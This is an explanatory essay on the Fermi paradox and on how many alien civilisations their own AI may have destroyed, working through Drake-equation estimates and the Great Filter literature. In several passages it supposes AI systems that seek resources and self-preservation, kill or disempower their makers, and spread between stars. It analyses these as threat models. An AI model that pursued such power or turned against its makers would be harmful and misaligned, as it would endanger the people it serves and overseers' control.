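# How many intelligent civilisations have been destroyed by their own artificial intelligence?

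## What exactly is being asked?

Astronomers have looked for signs of intelligent life beyond Earth for some sixty years and have found none. One proposed explanation is that intelligent species tend to build artificial intelligence (AI), which then destroys them. If that happens even some of the time, the galaxy may hold a number of dead civilisations, and the question is how many. Nobody has counted them, because the only civilisation anyone has observed is our own, which has built AI and has so far survived it.

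The question has three parts that people tend to treat as one. The empirical part is how many civilisations their own AI has destroyed. The evaluative part is how bad those losses were. The practical part is what people on Earth should do in response, which depends on the answers to the first two and on whether anything they could do would help.

Ethics alone cannot settle the empirical part of the question. Proving that the loss of a civilisation is the worst thing that can happen would not change how many have been lost. Two people who share every moral view could still put the number at zero and at a billion, because one thinks life almost never starts and the other thinks it starts nearly everywhere. Moral hopes have influenced this subject before. The astronomers Sagan and Newman held that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose interest in territory and aggression, which would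 leave only peaceful survivors who do not spread. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied that they gave no reason to expect this change to happen nearly as reliably as their explanation required, and that the theory looked like wishful thinking.

Values matter only in deciding which events to count. For example, it is partly a moral question whether a people who live comfortably under the rule of their machines have lost their civilisation. Once the definition is set, the number depends only on facts about the universe.

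### The silence, the filter and the equation

The puzzle behind this question is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects the memories of three colleagues who had lunch with Fermi at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. On the walk there, they had talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon that showed aliens stealing the city's trash cans. At lunch, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The witnesses disagree about his exact words, and the date is inferred largely from the cartoon, published on 20 May 1950. One of the three, Herbert York, also remembered Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluding that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York remembered Fermi's explanation for their absence less clearly, but thought Fermi had suggested that interstellar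 flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it. Destruction by AI is one possible reason they might not last.

The name "Fermi paradox" now refers to the apparent conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists several that a galaxy-spanning civilisation might leave, including an artificial radio beacon, waste heat from structures built around stars, and artefacts in our own solar system.

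Hanson approached the paradox by listing nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe: the right star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity is at now, and an explosion of colonisation. He argued that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced anything that completed all nine, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. He called whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a lasting civilisation that spreads through space the Great Filter.

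The filter's position matters for humanity. In the current terminology, used in *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), an early filter lies before our present stage, for instance at the origin of life, and a late filter lies after it. The easier it was for life to get as far as us, the more of the filter must still be ahead. That is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where Are They?* (2008), hoped that probes would find Mars completely sterile.

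AI that kills its makers is a candidate for a late filter, but whether it is the Great Filter is a separate question from how many civilisations it has destroyed. Bostrom points out that a danger can only be the Great Filter if it destroys virtually every advanced civilisation, since a few survivors would be enough to fill the galaxy. AI could have destroyed a million civilisations without being the Great Filter, if a million others survived. It could also be lethal to every civilisation that builds it and yet have destroyed none in our galaxy, if an early filter prevented any from reaching the point of building it.

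The other standard tool is the Drake equation, which Frank Drake proposed in the 1960s to estimate the number $N$ of civilisations in the Milky Way that we might be able to communicate with:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

- $R_*$ is the rate at which stars form in the galaxy.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of those stars with planets.
- $n_e$ is the average number of planets per system that could support life.
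- $f_l$ is the fraction of those planets on which life develops.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of living planets that develop intelligent life.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of civilisations that develop technology fit for interstellar communication.
- $L$, the longevity, is the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

Observation has now given values for the first three factors, as Wilman and colleagues note, while the fraction of planets that develop life and the fraction of those that develop technology remain generally unconstrained. AI has no factor of its own and can enter the equation only by shortening $L$. The equation does not distinguish a civilisation that fell silent because of its AI from one that fell silent because of a plague.

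### What counts as destruction by one's own AI

Much of the discussion concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every intellectual task. The astronomer Michael Garrett adds in The Conversation that such a system would not be limited to the speed at which humans learn. But AI could also end a civilisation without being superintelligent, or without killing its members.

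Under a strict definition, an AI has destroyed a civilisation only if the AI's own actions wiped out its members. Under a broad definition, the AI need only have played a necessary part in their extinction, or in their permanently and unwillingly losing control of their future. Five cases test both definitions.

| What happens | Strict | Broad | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills its makers and survives | Counts | Counts | The AI |
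| Makers and AI perish together | Counts | Counts | Ruins |
| AI-run weapons start a war that people had prepared | Does not count | Counts | Ruins |
| The makers live on without power | Does not count | Counts | The AI and its makers |
| The makers willingly give way to machine successors | Does not count | Does not count | The successors |

An AI that destroys its makers and survives is the clearest case of destruction, but it fits the Great Filter worst. Hanson's filter concerns whether anything spreads, and he expected the colonists to be machine intelligences, either artificial or copied from human minds. An AI that killed its makers and then settled the galaxy would therefore have passed his filter. This is an expanding outcome, in which the AI survives its makers and spreads in a way that someone could see from afar. In a quiet outcome, the makers are gone and nothing visible spreads,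 because the AI also perished, stayed at home or hid its activity. Whether an AI would stay at home is disputed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges Popov's recent proposal that AI acts as a "rationality filter" by removing the human desire for prestige that drives expansion. The paper accepts that AI might give up planting flags and sending crews, but argues that it could still have good reasons to send discreet probes, such as preserving knowledge.

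The war is harder to classify. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, includes it among the ways a civilisation could be ruined. Rival groups hand military decisions to AI well before any superintelligence exists, and the speed of those decisions escalates a conflict further than anyone intended. In that scenario people had the quarrel, built the bombs and chose the targets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the view that present and near-future AI threatens society seriously only in combination with human failings, and on that view it seems odd to say that AI destroyed the civilisation. The broad definition counts the war as destruction by AI only if the makers would have survived the crisis without AI. Without some condition of this kind, every war fought by a civilisation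 that runs everything on AI would count. Even with it there will be awkward cases, such as a war that AI started a few days before the generals would have started it themselves.

The literature already has a category for makers who survive but lose power. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) likewise separates literal extinction from other comparably undesirable outcomes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* recalls an earlier writer's argument that humans might end up as passengers in the conquest of space. Such cases are hard to count because a civilisation can lose power gradually over centuries, so its fall may have no date. A distant astronomer who picked up the machines' radio traffic could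 hardly tell whether their makers were content, captive or long dead.

Willing succession counts under neither definition, because nobody destroys anybody. For example, the last biological generation might live out its days, choose to have no children, and regard the machines as its heirs. Hanson would call those machines descendants. Readers who think the end of a biological species is a loss however it happens will want to include these cases, but that is a moral disagreement that astronomical observation can't resolve. Succession may also be only partly willing. If nine-tenths of a people choose to go and the machines remove the rest, what happens to the rest is much closer to the first row of the table.

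The same history can give very different totals depending on what counts as destruction by AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a thousand civilisations built AI. Superintelligences killed ten of them and survived, another ten died along with their machines, eighty fell in wars started by AI weapons, three hundred lost power to AI but survived, and a hundred willingly let AI succeed them. A strict count includes only the first two groups and gives 20. A broad count adds the wars and the losses of power, which brings the total to 400, and including the willing successions raises it to 500.

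The word "own" also excludes civilisations destroyed by another civilisation's AI. Wilman and colleagues discuss the "deadly probes" scenario, in which self-replicating machines roam the galaxy and destroy young civilisations. If a superintelligence destroyed its makers and then a hundred neighbouring civilisations, only its makers would count.

### How many, where and by when

"How many" can mean now or ever. The Drake equation gives the number of civilisations detectable at one time, but the total number destroyed grows over time. If a new civilisation appeared in the galaxy every thousand years and each lasted a thousand years, about one would be alive at any moment, and ten million would have existed over ten billion years. We could therefore detect no civilisations today even if a great many had been destroyed.

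The count also has to be limited to a region. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so light from its far side takes tens of thousands of years to reach us. If a civilisation 60,000 light years away died 10,000 years ago, no evidence of its death can have reached Earth yet. When two events are so far apart that light could not travel from either to the other, relativity also implies that there is no fact about which came first, and observers moving relative to each other can put them in different orders. The phrase "have been destroyed" therefore has no fixed meaning for events separated in this way.

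This problem doesn't arise inside our past light cone, the set of all places and times from which light, or anything slower, could have reached us by now. Every observer agrees that events there lie in our past, and all our evidence comes from there. When Hanson reasons from the lack of visible aliens, he uses the smaller past light cone of a million years ago, which leaves colonists time to arrive and visibly rebuild a place.

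Without a boundary the answer may be useless. Bostrom observes that if the universe is infinite and holds infinitely many stars, it is virtually certain to contain infinitely many intelligent species, however improbable each one is. The same goes for species that die by their own AI. Divide space into regions of equal size and suppose that each has the same chance $p$ of containing at least one such death. Among $n$ regions the expected number with a death is $np$, which grows without limit as $n$ does, and if the regions are independent the total is infinite with probability one. This holds for $p$ of one half and for $p$ of one in a trillion trillion. It would hold equally for civilisations destroyed by their own breweries, provided that the chance is not exactly zero. So the bare count cannot distinguish a universe where AI is nearly always fatal from one where it almost never is. (Infinite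 populations make trouble for ethics as well, but that belongs to the evaluative part.)

The most workable version of the question is therefore how many civilisations in the Milky Way have been destroyed by their own AI, on the strict or the broad definition, within our past light cone. The other galaxies in the light cone are a second, much larger region to consider. We can also ask what fraction of the civilisations that build AI are destroyed by it. This fraction is more useful than the count for people deciding what to do on Earth. It would be fairly reassuring if AI had destroyed a million civilisations out of a trillion, but not if it had destroyed three out of three.

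### How AI entered the discussion

The idea of killer machines came into this subject from fiction. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, gave a name to the idea that roving machines keep the galaxy quiet, and the astronomer and novelist David Brin considered the possibility in a 1983 scientific paper on what he called the Great Silence. Those machines came from elsewhere, but by September 1996 people were also discussing whether a civilisation's own AI might be its filter. That month, a correspondent on a mailing list suggested that AIs would have to be benevolent, and able to contain ruthless systems, or "the whole thing comes down". Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that if the filter is ahead of us, humanity has about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of starting a wave of colonisation, and people should become obsessive about finding and avoiding disasters.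 Bostrom's 2008 essay lists superintelligence with destructive goals as an existential risk, between nanotechnology weapons and physics experiments, and gives it no special prominence.

Mark Bailey wrote *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023) for the American intelligence community while chairing a department at National Intelligence University. He argues that AI is the leading candidate, largely by ruling out the others. Natural catastrophes seem too rare, since one estimate he cites puts the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000. Climate change is slow enough for a capable species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, states fear retaliation, and humanity has already survived them. That leaves technology that spreads easily and that its makers do not understand, and Bailey thinks AI fits that description best.

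He then explains why AI might be lethal. An advanced AI would in effect be a second intelligent species on the same planet, and the last time two such species met, the Neanderthals died out. High intelligence can go with any goal, so there is no reason to expect an AI to share its makers' goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more power and a secure existence, so the AI would be in competition with its makers. An AI that can rewrite its own code would also have reason to make itself more intelligent, and each improvement could speed up the next until it became a superintelligence.

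The account of the danger is familiar and does not depend on astronomy. Bailey's elimination of other candidates for the filter is weaker. His figure for natural extinction covers only how quickly nature kills a species like ours once it exists, whereas Hanson put most of the filter in how hard it is for such a species to arise. Bailey rejects the idea that life is rare on the grounds that it would make Earth special, but Bostrom had already pointed out that every observer will find itself on a planet where intelligent life arose, however rare such life may be. Bailey also warns at length that survivors underestimate the catastrophes that could have killed them, yet he treats survival of the Cold War as a point in favour of nuclear weapons. He concedes that there is currently no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter.

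The idea has since become commonplace. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) mentions the widespread use of AI and robotics in passing, among the threats known as the great filter. Bailey had written out the Drake equation but put no numbers into it. Garrett added numbers in 2024, including a lifetime for civilisations that build AI.

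## Can a number be calculated?

As a matter of bookkeeping, the count is a product of three factors:

$$D = C \cdot a \cdot k$$

- $C$ is the number of civilisations that have ever arisen in the region.
- $a$ is the share of them that built advanced AI.
- $k$ is the share of those builders that their own AI destroyed, on the strict or the broad definition.

If a thousand civilisations arose, half of them built advanced AI, and it destroyed a tenth of those that built it, then $D$ is 50. Nobody has measured any of these factors, and most published work estimates quantities other than $D$.

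That something is usually the $N$ of the Drake equation, the number of civilisations detectable at one time. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), point out that the first six Drake factors all describe how often communicating civilisations appear. One can therefore collapse them into a single birth rate, $\Gamma$, and write $N = \Gamma L$. If the birth rate has held steady for $T$ years, then $C = \Gamma T$, and it follows that

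$$C = \frac{N\,T}{L}$$

For any given $N$, then, shorter lives mean more dead.

### Garrett's argument

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that AI and later superintelligence appear early in their history. Before superintelligence, the main danger is the automated war already described. Once superintelligence exists, it might regard its makers as a drain on energy and space and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anybody, since an AI would gain little from body parts that decay and need constant upkeep.

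A species living on several planets could survive losing one of them to AI and learn from the disaster. It could also test advanced AI somewhere isolated. But AI is largely a computational problem and can improve with almost no physical constraint, while settling other planets means dealing with energy limits, materials and a hostile environment. Garrett thinks that superintelligence may be a few decades away for humanity, and a self-sustaining settlement many decades or possibly centuries away. If AI comes first everywhere, it matures while each civilisation still lives on one planet, almost all of them collapse, and $L$ is about 100 to 200 years.

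He puts this into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1. He also takes 0.1 for the product of the three factors that cover life, intelligence and technology, which he calls highly optimistic, and he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Together these give 0.01 civilisations a year, so $N$ is about $0.01\,L$, or one to two civilisations in the galaxy at any one time. He argues that with so few, it is unsurprising that surveys have found nothing.

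Only that last multiplication is a derivation. Garrett assumes that civilisations arise at this rate, that they all build AI, that AI comes before settlement and that it is nearly always fatal. Even the figure of 100 to 200 years is a judgement about how long settlement takes, and it holds only if the catastrophe has to come first. In the terms of the count, he sets $a$ at 1 and $k$ close to 1. (Whether other species would keep to our timetable is a matter for the section on reasoning from our own case.)

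The agreement with the silent sky adds little support, because very different inputs give the same $N$. If the factors for life, intelligence and technology multiply to one in a hundred million instead of one in ten, a civilisation appears once in a billion years. If each lasts a billion years, $N$ is again 1.

### From one living civilisation to a hundred million dead

Garrett calculates only $N$, but his figures also imply how many civilisations have died. A birth rate of 0.01 a year over ten billion years gives 100 million civilisations, of which one or two are still alive. On his account, AI destroyed nearly all the others.

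The following figures, also worked out here and not taken from any source, show how little $N$ reveals about the total.

| One civilisation appears every | Each lasts | Alive at once ($N$) | Total in ten billion years ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 years | 1 | 100 million |
| 5,000 years | 5,000 years | 1 | 2 million |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 billion years | 1 | 10 |

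Even if astronomers could establish that $N$ is 1, we would still not know which row applies, so a low $N$ does not limit how many civilisations have died.

The figure of 100 million is rough even on Garrett's own premises, because it assumes that civilisations have appeared at a constant rate since the galaxy was young and ignores the time they take to evolve. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, take about four billion years as the typical time from the first life on a planet to an industrial species. Subtracting that from the ten billion years reduces the total to about 60 million.

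They also give a reason to think the number must be much lower. They leave out the hottest stars, stars with too few heavy elements to form rocky planets, and stars in the crowded galactic bulge. That leaves between 100,000 and ten million habitable Earth-like planets in the galaxy. If each produces a technological civilisation at most once, as they assume, there can't have been more than ten million civilisations, which rules out 100 million.

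Rahvar and Rouhani's optimistic case assumes a million such planets, each habitable for five billion years and each producing one technological species. A civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average, and $N$ stays at or below 1 only if civilisations last no more than about 5,000 years. A million would arise in all, mostly one after another. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this lifetime is an upper bound implied by the silence, not a prediction. The bound isn't firm, because they concede that lifetimes of up to about 100,000 years would also fit, with several civilisations overlapping without noticing each other.

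Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, estimated the birth rate directly from the lack of detections, without using the Drake factors. He treated the radiation from each source as a shell expanding at the speed of light and calculated how likely it is that no shell has crossed Earth during 60 years of searching. The average duration of the emissions cancels out of the calculation, so the result limits the birth rate whatever $L$ may be. With 95% credibility, the galaxy produces fewer than about one to five sources per century, depending on how optimistic the initial assumptions are.

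Garrett's rate of one per century is at the strict end of that range, so 60 years without a detected signal do not rule it out. A rate of five per century over ten billion years would give a total of 500 million, but Grimaldi assumes a steady rate for only a few hundred thousand years, so extending it to ten billion is speculative. He also assumes that no signals reached us, but astronomers may have missed them, in which case the true rate could be higher.

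### The same L with nobody dead

Garrett has since given a good reason not to read $L$ as a lifespan. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) uses the same 0.01 and the same 100 to 200 years, with the same result of one or two civilisations. But the years now measure how long a civilisation's technology stays within the range of our instruments, which Garrett calls the detection window, $\tau_d$.

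The model treats technology as a quantity $K$ that grows exponentially at a rate $\alpha$. Below some level $K_{\min}$ its traces are too faint for us to see, and above $K_{\max}$ it works by means that we cannot yet detect. The time spent between the two levels is

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett takes the upper level to be about a million times the lower, though the exact ratio matters little because the window depends on its logarithm. If technology doubles every 100 years, the window lasts about 2,000 years. If it doubles every 25 years, the window lasts about 500. Garrett's doubling time for the early AI era is five years, which gives a window of about 100. In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) estimates a window of 20 years or less for machine civilisations that improve themselves. Earth has already moved some way in this direction.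 Within about fifty years, a few powerful broadcasting antennas gave way to billions of weak, directional digital devices, which are much harder to detect from another star.

Garrett lists several things that could keep a civilisation detectable for longer, such as automatic beacons that outlive their builders, enormous structures around stars, or a deliberate halt to development. His general point holds despite these exceptions. On this account, civilisations may be "abundant and long-lived", and he explicitly contrasts their disappearance from view with self-destruction.

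The same equation with the same numbers can therefore describe 100 million dead civilisations, 100 million that changed their equipment, or a mixture of the two. Garrett allows that a machine civilisation might arise because its makers lost control of it, and in some of those cases the makers would be dead while their AI flourished unseen. The strict definition would count every such case, but we could not tell from $N$ or $L$ how many there were.

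### How likely is an empty galaxy?

All these totals assume that life and intelligence arise fairly often. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this assumption is unjustified and that it produces the Fermi paradox.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy model that multiplies nine factors to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. In this model, we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The usual practice is to use a best guess for each factor, which here is 0.1. Their product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The probability that it contains none would then be $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

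They then drew each factor at random from its range, many times over, instead of fixing it at 0.1. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But a minority of high draws raises that average, and the median draw gives only about nine expected civilisations (calculated for this report, not by them). A few low factors are enough to bring the product close to zero. Each best guess was reasonable, but it was a mistake to multiply them as though they were certain.

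The first of two ways they did this for the real Drake equation was to recombine the published estimates for each factor at random, as a rough picture of what the research community believes. The mean value of $N$ was 53 million and the median was 100, but in 30% of the combinations $N$ was below 1, and in 10% we were alone in the observable universe.

Their second calculation used ranges that they judged to reflect the actual state of the science. Most of these are moderate. The longevity $L$, for example, runs from 100 years to ten billion, with each power of ten equally likely. The exception is $f_l$, the fraction of suitable planets on which life develops, which they write as

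$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time in suitable chemical conditions, $V$ is the volume of material in those conditions, and $t$ is the time available. The time is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. The volume is uncertain by some 20 orders of magnitude, since life might have been able to start in a whole ocean or only in thin films near a source of heat. The rate is far more uncertain, because it depends on how large a molecular system has to come together by chance. The odds fall exponentially with size, so even modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues let $\lambda V t$ spread over some 200 orders of magnitude and centred it on one origin of life per planet, a generous choice that works against their conclusion.

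These inputs give a mean of 27 million for $N$, but a median of 0.32. Before accounting for our failure to detect other civilisations, they imply a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

The count is zero if no other civilisation ever arose. Being alone today is not enough, because $N$ counts only civilisations that exist now, and Garrett's galaxy is almost empty today though 100 million civilisations have died in it. Removing $L$ from their second calculation gives the probability that the inputs produce no other civilisation in ten billion years. A rough reworking, again not theirs, puts this at about 44% for the galaxy and 36% for the observable universe. These figures are only a little lower than those for being alone today, because in most of the model's empty universes, life is so improbable that it never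 starts anywhere else. On these inputs, the probability that no AI in the Milky Way has ever destroyed its makers is therefore at least about 44%.

They then updated the figures because nobody has found another civilisation. How much this changes them depends on what one thinks astronomers' searches have established.

| What we have observed | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median $f_l$ | Median $L$ (years) |
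|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 450,000 |
| None using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ | 900,000 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ | 1 million |

The large changes in the lower rows depend on what civilisations, or the AIs that replaced them, would do if they survived, and on whether we would see it. The next section covers both questions.

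The last two columns matter most for AI. Silence lowers the estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, but it lowers the estimate for longevity by a factor of about two at most. Suppose we know that one number lies between 0.1 and 1 and another lies between $10^{-100}$ and 1, and we then learn that their product is below $10^{-20}$. The second number must account for nearly all of the result, because the first can't be below 0.1. Longevity is much like the first number. Its shortest allowed value, 100 years, is only ten thousand times shorter than the median, while the fraction of planets with life could fall by dozens of orders of magnitude.

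The silence therefore gives very little reason to think that civilisations die young, from AI or from anything else. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could fail if we understood the early steps well enough to shrink the uncertainty about them to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of intelligent species that become detectable turned out to be extremely uncertain too.

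### Does the answer depend on the inputs?

The result depends heavily on the assumed odds of life starting. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran a similar simulation but gave the origin of life a spread of about three orders of magnitude instead of fifty. The reason was pragmatic, since nobody can test the claim that life is so rare that explaining it requires a universe vastly larger than the observable one. But the claim being untestable is not evidence that life starts easily. This choice alone lowered the probability that the observable universe holds no detectable intelligence to 0.13%, though for the Milky Way it was still 36%. When De Visscher tried much lower odds for life, with a wider spread, the probabilities rose to about 70% for the observable universe and 95% for the Milky Way.

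*On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* narrows the range in another way. It treats the middle Drake factors as conditional probabilities, since intelligence requires life and life requires a planet, and assumes each is at least one tenth. The dependence is real, but it does not imply a minimum of one tenth, because a planet may be necessary for life and still have only one chance in a trillion trillion of producing it.

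*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) uses humanity's existence as a data point. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is $n$, the probability that it contains at least one is $1 - e^{-n}$. Values of $n$ below 0.051 would make the existence of even one civilisation less than 5% likely, so Baak and Snoek discard them. When they re-ran the second calculation of Sandberg and colleagues, they got a 26% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, compared with 38% in the original. Discarding the low values of $n$ reduced this to 2.4%. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy fell much less, from 48% to 32%.

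The method works only if our existence is evidence about how easily civilisations arise. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that this is disputed, and Kipping and Lewis hold that our existence is no evidence at all, because nobody could have observed the alternative. But even someone who agrees with Baak and Snoek should think there is about a one in three chance that we are the only civilisation in the Milky Way.

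### How many have ever arisen?

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, come closest to estimating $C$. They drop $L$ from the Drake equation altogether and ask how many technological species have ever existed, whether for a century or for a billion years. Their equation has only two factors:

$$A = N_{ast} \cdot f_{bt}$$

$N_{ast}$ is the number of planets in the habitable zones of their stars, estimated at about 60 billion in our galaxy and $4 \times 10^{21}$ in the observable universe. $f_{bt}$ is the probability that such a planet ever produces a technological species.

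They calculate how low $f_{bt}$ would have to be for us to be alone. They do not try to estimate its actual value, because there is no theory to guide them and only one known case. If the probability per planet is greater than one in 60 billion, another technological species has probably arisen in the Milky Way at some time. For the observable universe, they set the threshold at $2.5 \times 10^{-24}$. At that value, a technological species would appear in only one of a hundred re-runs of cosmic history.

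These thresholds are very small, but they don't show that other civilisations have existed. We could call one in 60 billion too pessimistic only if we already had some idea of how often life starts, and the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues use include far lower probabilities. Frank and Sullivan's method converts any estimate of $f_{bt}$ into an expected number of civilisations. Someone who puts it at $10^{-15}$, for instance, should expect no others in the Milky Way but about four million in the observable universe. So even if no civilisation in our galaxy has been destroyed by its own AI, a great many elsewhere could have been.

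Garrett's total also depends on the number of suitable planets. His astronomical factors amount to a billion of them over ten billion years. With 60 billion planets and his one-in-ten chance of a technological species on each, six billion civilisations would have arisen in the galaxy. The same chance gives one million civilisations if there are ten million planets, the top of Rahvar and Rouhani's range. So even the part of the problem that astronomers can observe is very uncertain, mostly because a planet in a habitable zone may be uninhabitable because it has no air or water.

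Kipping and Lewis argue that the galaxy is probably either nearly full of civilisations or nearly empty. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined adding an unknown chemical to a row of beakers of water. One would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, since it would dissolve in about half only if the small differences between beakers happened to straddle the exact point at which it dissolves. The same reasoning may apply to planets. If the ratio of civilisations' births to deaths could be of any order of magnitude, a galaxy should be close to one extreme or the other, and ours does not look full.

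But even if the galaxy is empty, the number of civilisations that have died remains unknown, because the ratio of births to deaths is low both when few civilisations arise and when many arise but die quickly.

### The shares that build AI and die of it

The other two factors have attracted much less attention than $C$. De Visscher included a separate factor for AI, assuming that building an AI able to communicate between the stars is about as hard for a species as learning to do so itself. That puts the share $a$ anywhere from 1% to 100%. The assumption is a reasonable placeholder, but no observations support it. At 1%, only a million of Garrett's 100 million civilisations would ever have faced the danger.

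$k$ does not even have a placeholder value. Garrett's argument works only if $k$ is close to 1. De Visscher gives artificial intelligences a median lifetime of a million years and biological ones a thousand, but does not say that the machines kill their makers. The makers could equally well die of something else and leave the machines behind.

Jaynes's beaker example suggests that $k$ could also be near 0 or near 1. If advanced AI is lethal for some general reason, such as the difficulty of giving any mind the right goals, it should be lethal almost everywhere. If most species find a solution to that difficulty, AI should destroy hardly any of them. This argument is weaker than the one about planets because civilisations, unlike beakers, make choices, and half of them might well choose badly.

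### Zero to a hundred million

Inputs that serious researchers have used therefore allow anything from zero to about 100 million civilisations destroyed by their own AI in one galaxy. With the larger count of planets, the top figure would be in the billions. This range has no central estimate, and nothing favours 50 million over any other number. Someone who gave zero and 100 million a 50% chance each would calculate an average of 50 million while being certain that it was wrong.

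Proof that advanced AI always destroys its makers would not narrow the range, because there may never have been any makers besides us. Learning that 100 million civilisations had arisen would not be enough either, because AI might have destroyed anywhere from none to all of them.

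## What does the silence of the sky rule out?

An AI that has killed its makers may keep running for a very long time. If it spreads from star to star, astronomers should be able to see its effects on the stars it takes over, or it should have taken over the Sun before humans evolved. Neither has happened, which is evidence against there having been many such AIs.

Hanson made the point in a parenthesis. In a blog post of November 2010 about filters that may lie ahead of us, he wrote that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The next day Katja Grace, who was writing about the same subject, published a post called "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". A later post on the forum LessWrong, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, turned Hanson's remark into a full argument. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals are bad for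 its makers.) In outline it runs:

1. An AI that destroys its makers will usually want more resources than its home planet holds.
2. To get them, it will spread to other stars.
3. If it spread, we would see it, or it would have reached Earth and we would not exist.
4. We exist, and we see nothing.
5. So few such AIs have arisen anywhere in our past light cone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, commented under the post that his colleagues had always thought so. In their view, unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the Great Filter, because the absence of AIs travelling through space also needs explaining. He suspected, and hoped, that some hidden factor makes civilisations rare.

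None of this makes AI safe, because an early filter would keep the sky silent however lethal AI might be.

### Would an AI that killed its makers spread?

The first two premises rely on the idea, seen earlier in Bailey, that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, applies this idea to advanced extraterrestrial civilisations. An AI built to forecast the weather can forecast better with more computers, and one built to maintain a shrine can do so for longer with spare materials and no rivals. A single star has limited matter and energy, so an AI whose goal has no upper limit always has some reason to take another star.

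It is less clear whether an AI with a goal it could finish would spread to other stars. An AI with the goal of building one bridge might stop when the bridge was finished, or it might keep adding guards and backups in case something knocked the bridge down. Whether it would travel to another star to make the bridge slightly safer depends on its other goals.

Fear is another motive. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that even a peaceful species should expect evolution to produce an aggressive one somewhere, and should settle its neighbourhood first in self-defence. An AI could reason the same way.

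Sending a machine across the galaxy appears to take little energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, a trivial amount for a civilisation with industry in space. At that speed a probe crosses the galaxy in about ten million years, and the galaxy is old enough for a thousand such crossings in succession. Faster probes would take far less time, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) mentions an estimate of 650,000 years for machines that copy themselves to fill the whole galaxy.

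People have looked for flaws in this reasoning since the 1970s. One suggestion is that settlement spreads unevenly and leaves large empty regions, and that we live in one. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points out that in some models of this kind, the empty regions form because some worlds suit settlers better than others. Those differences would matter much less for machines, which don't need air or a mild climate.

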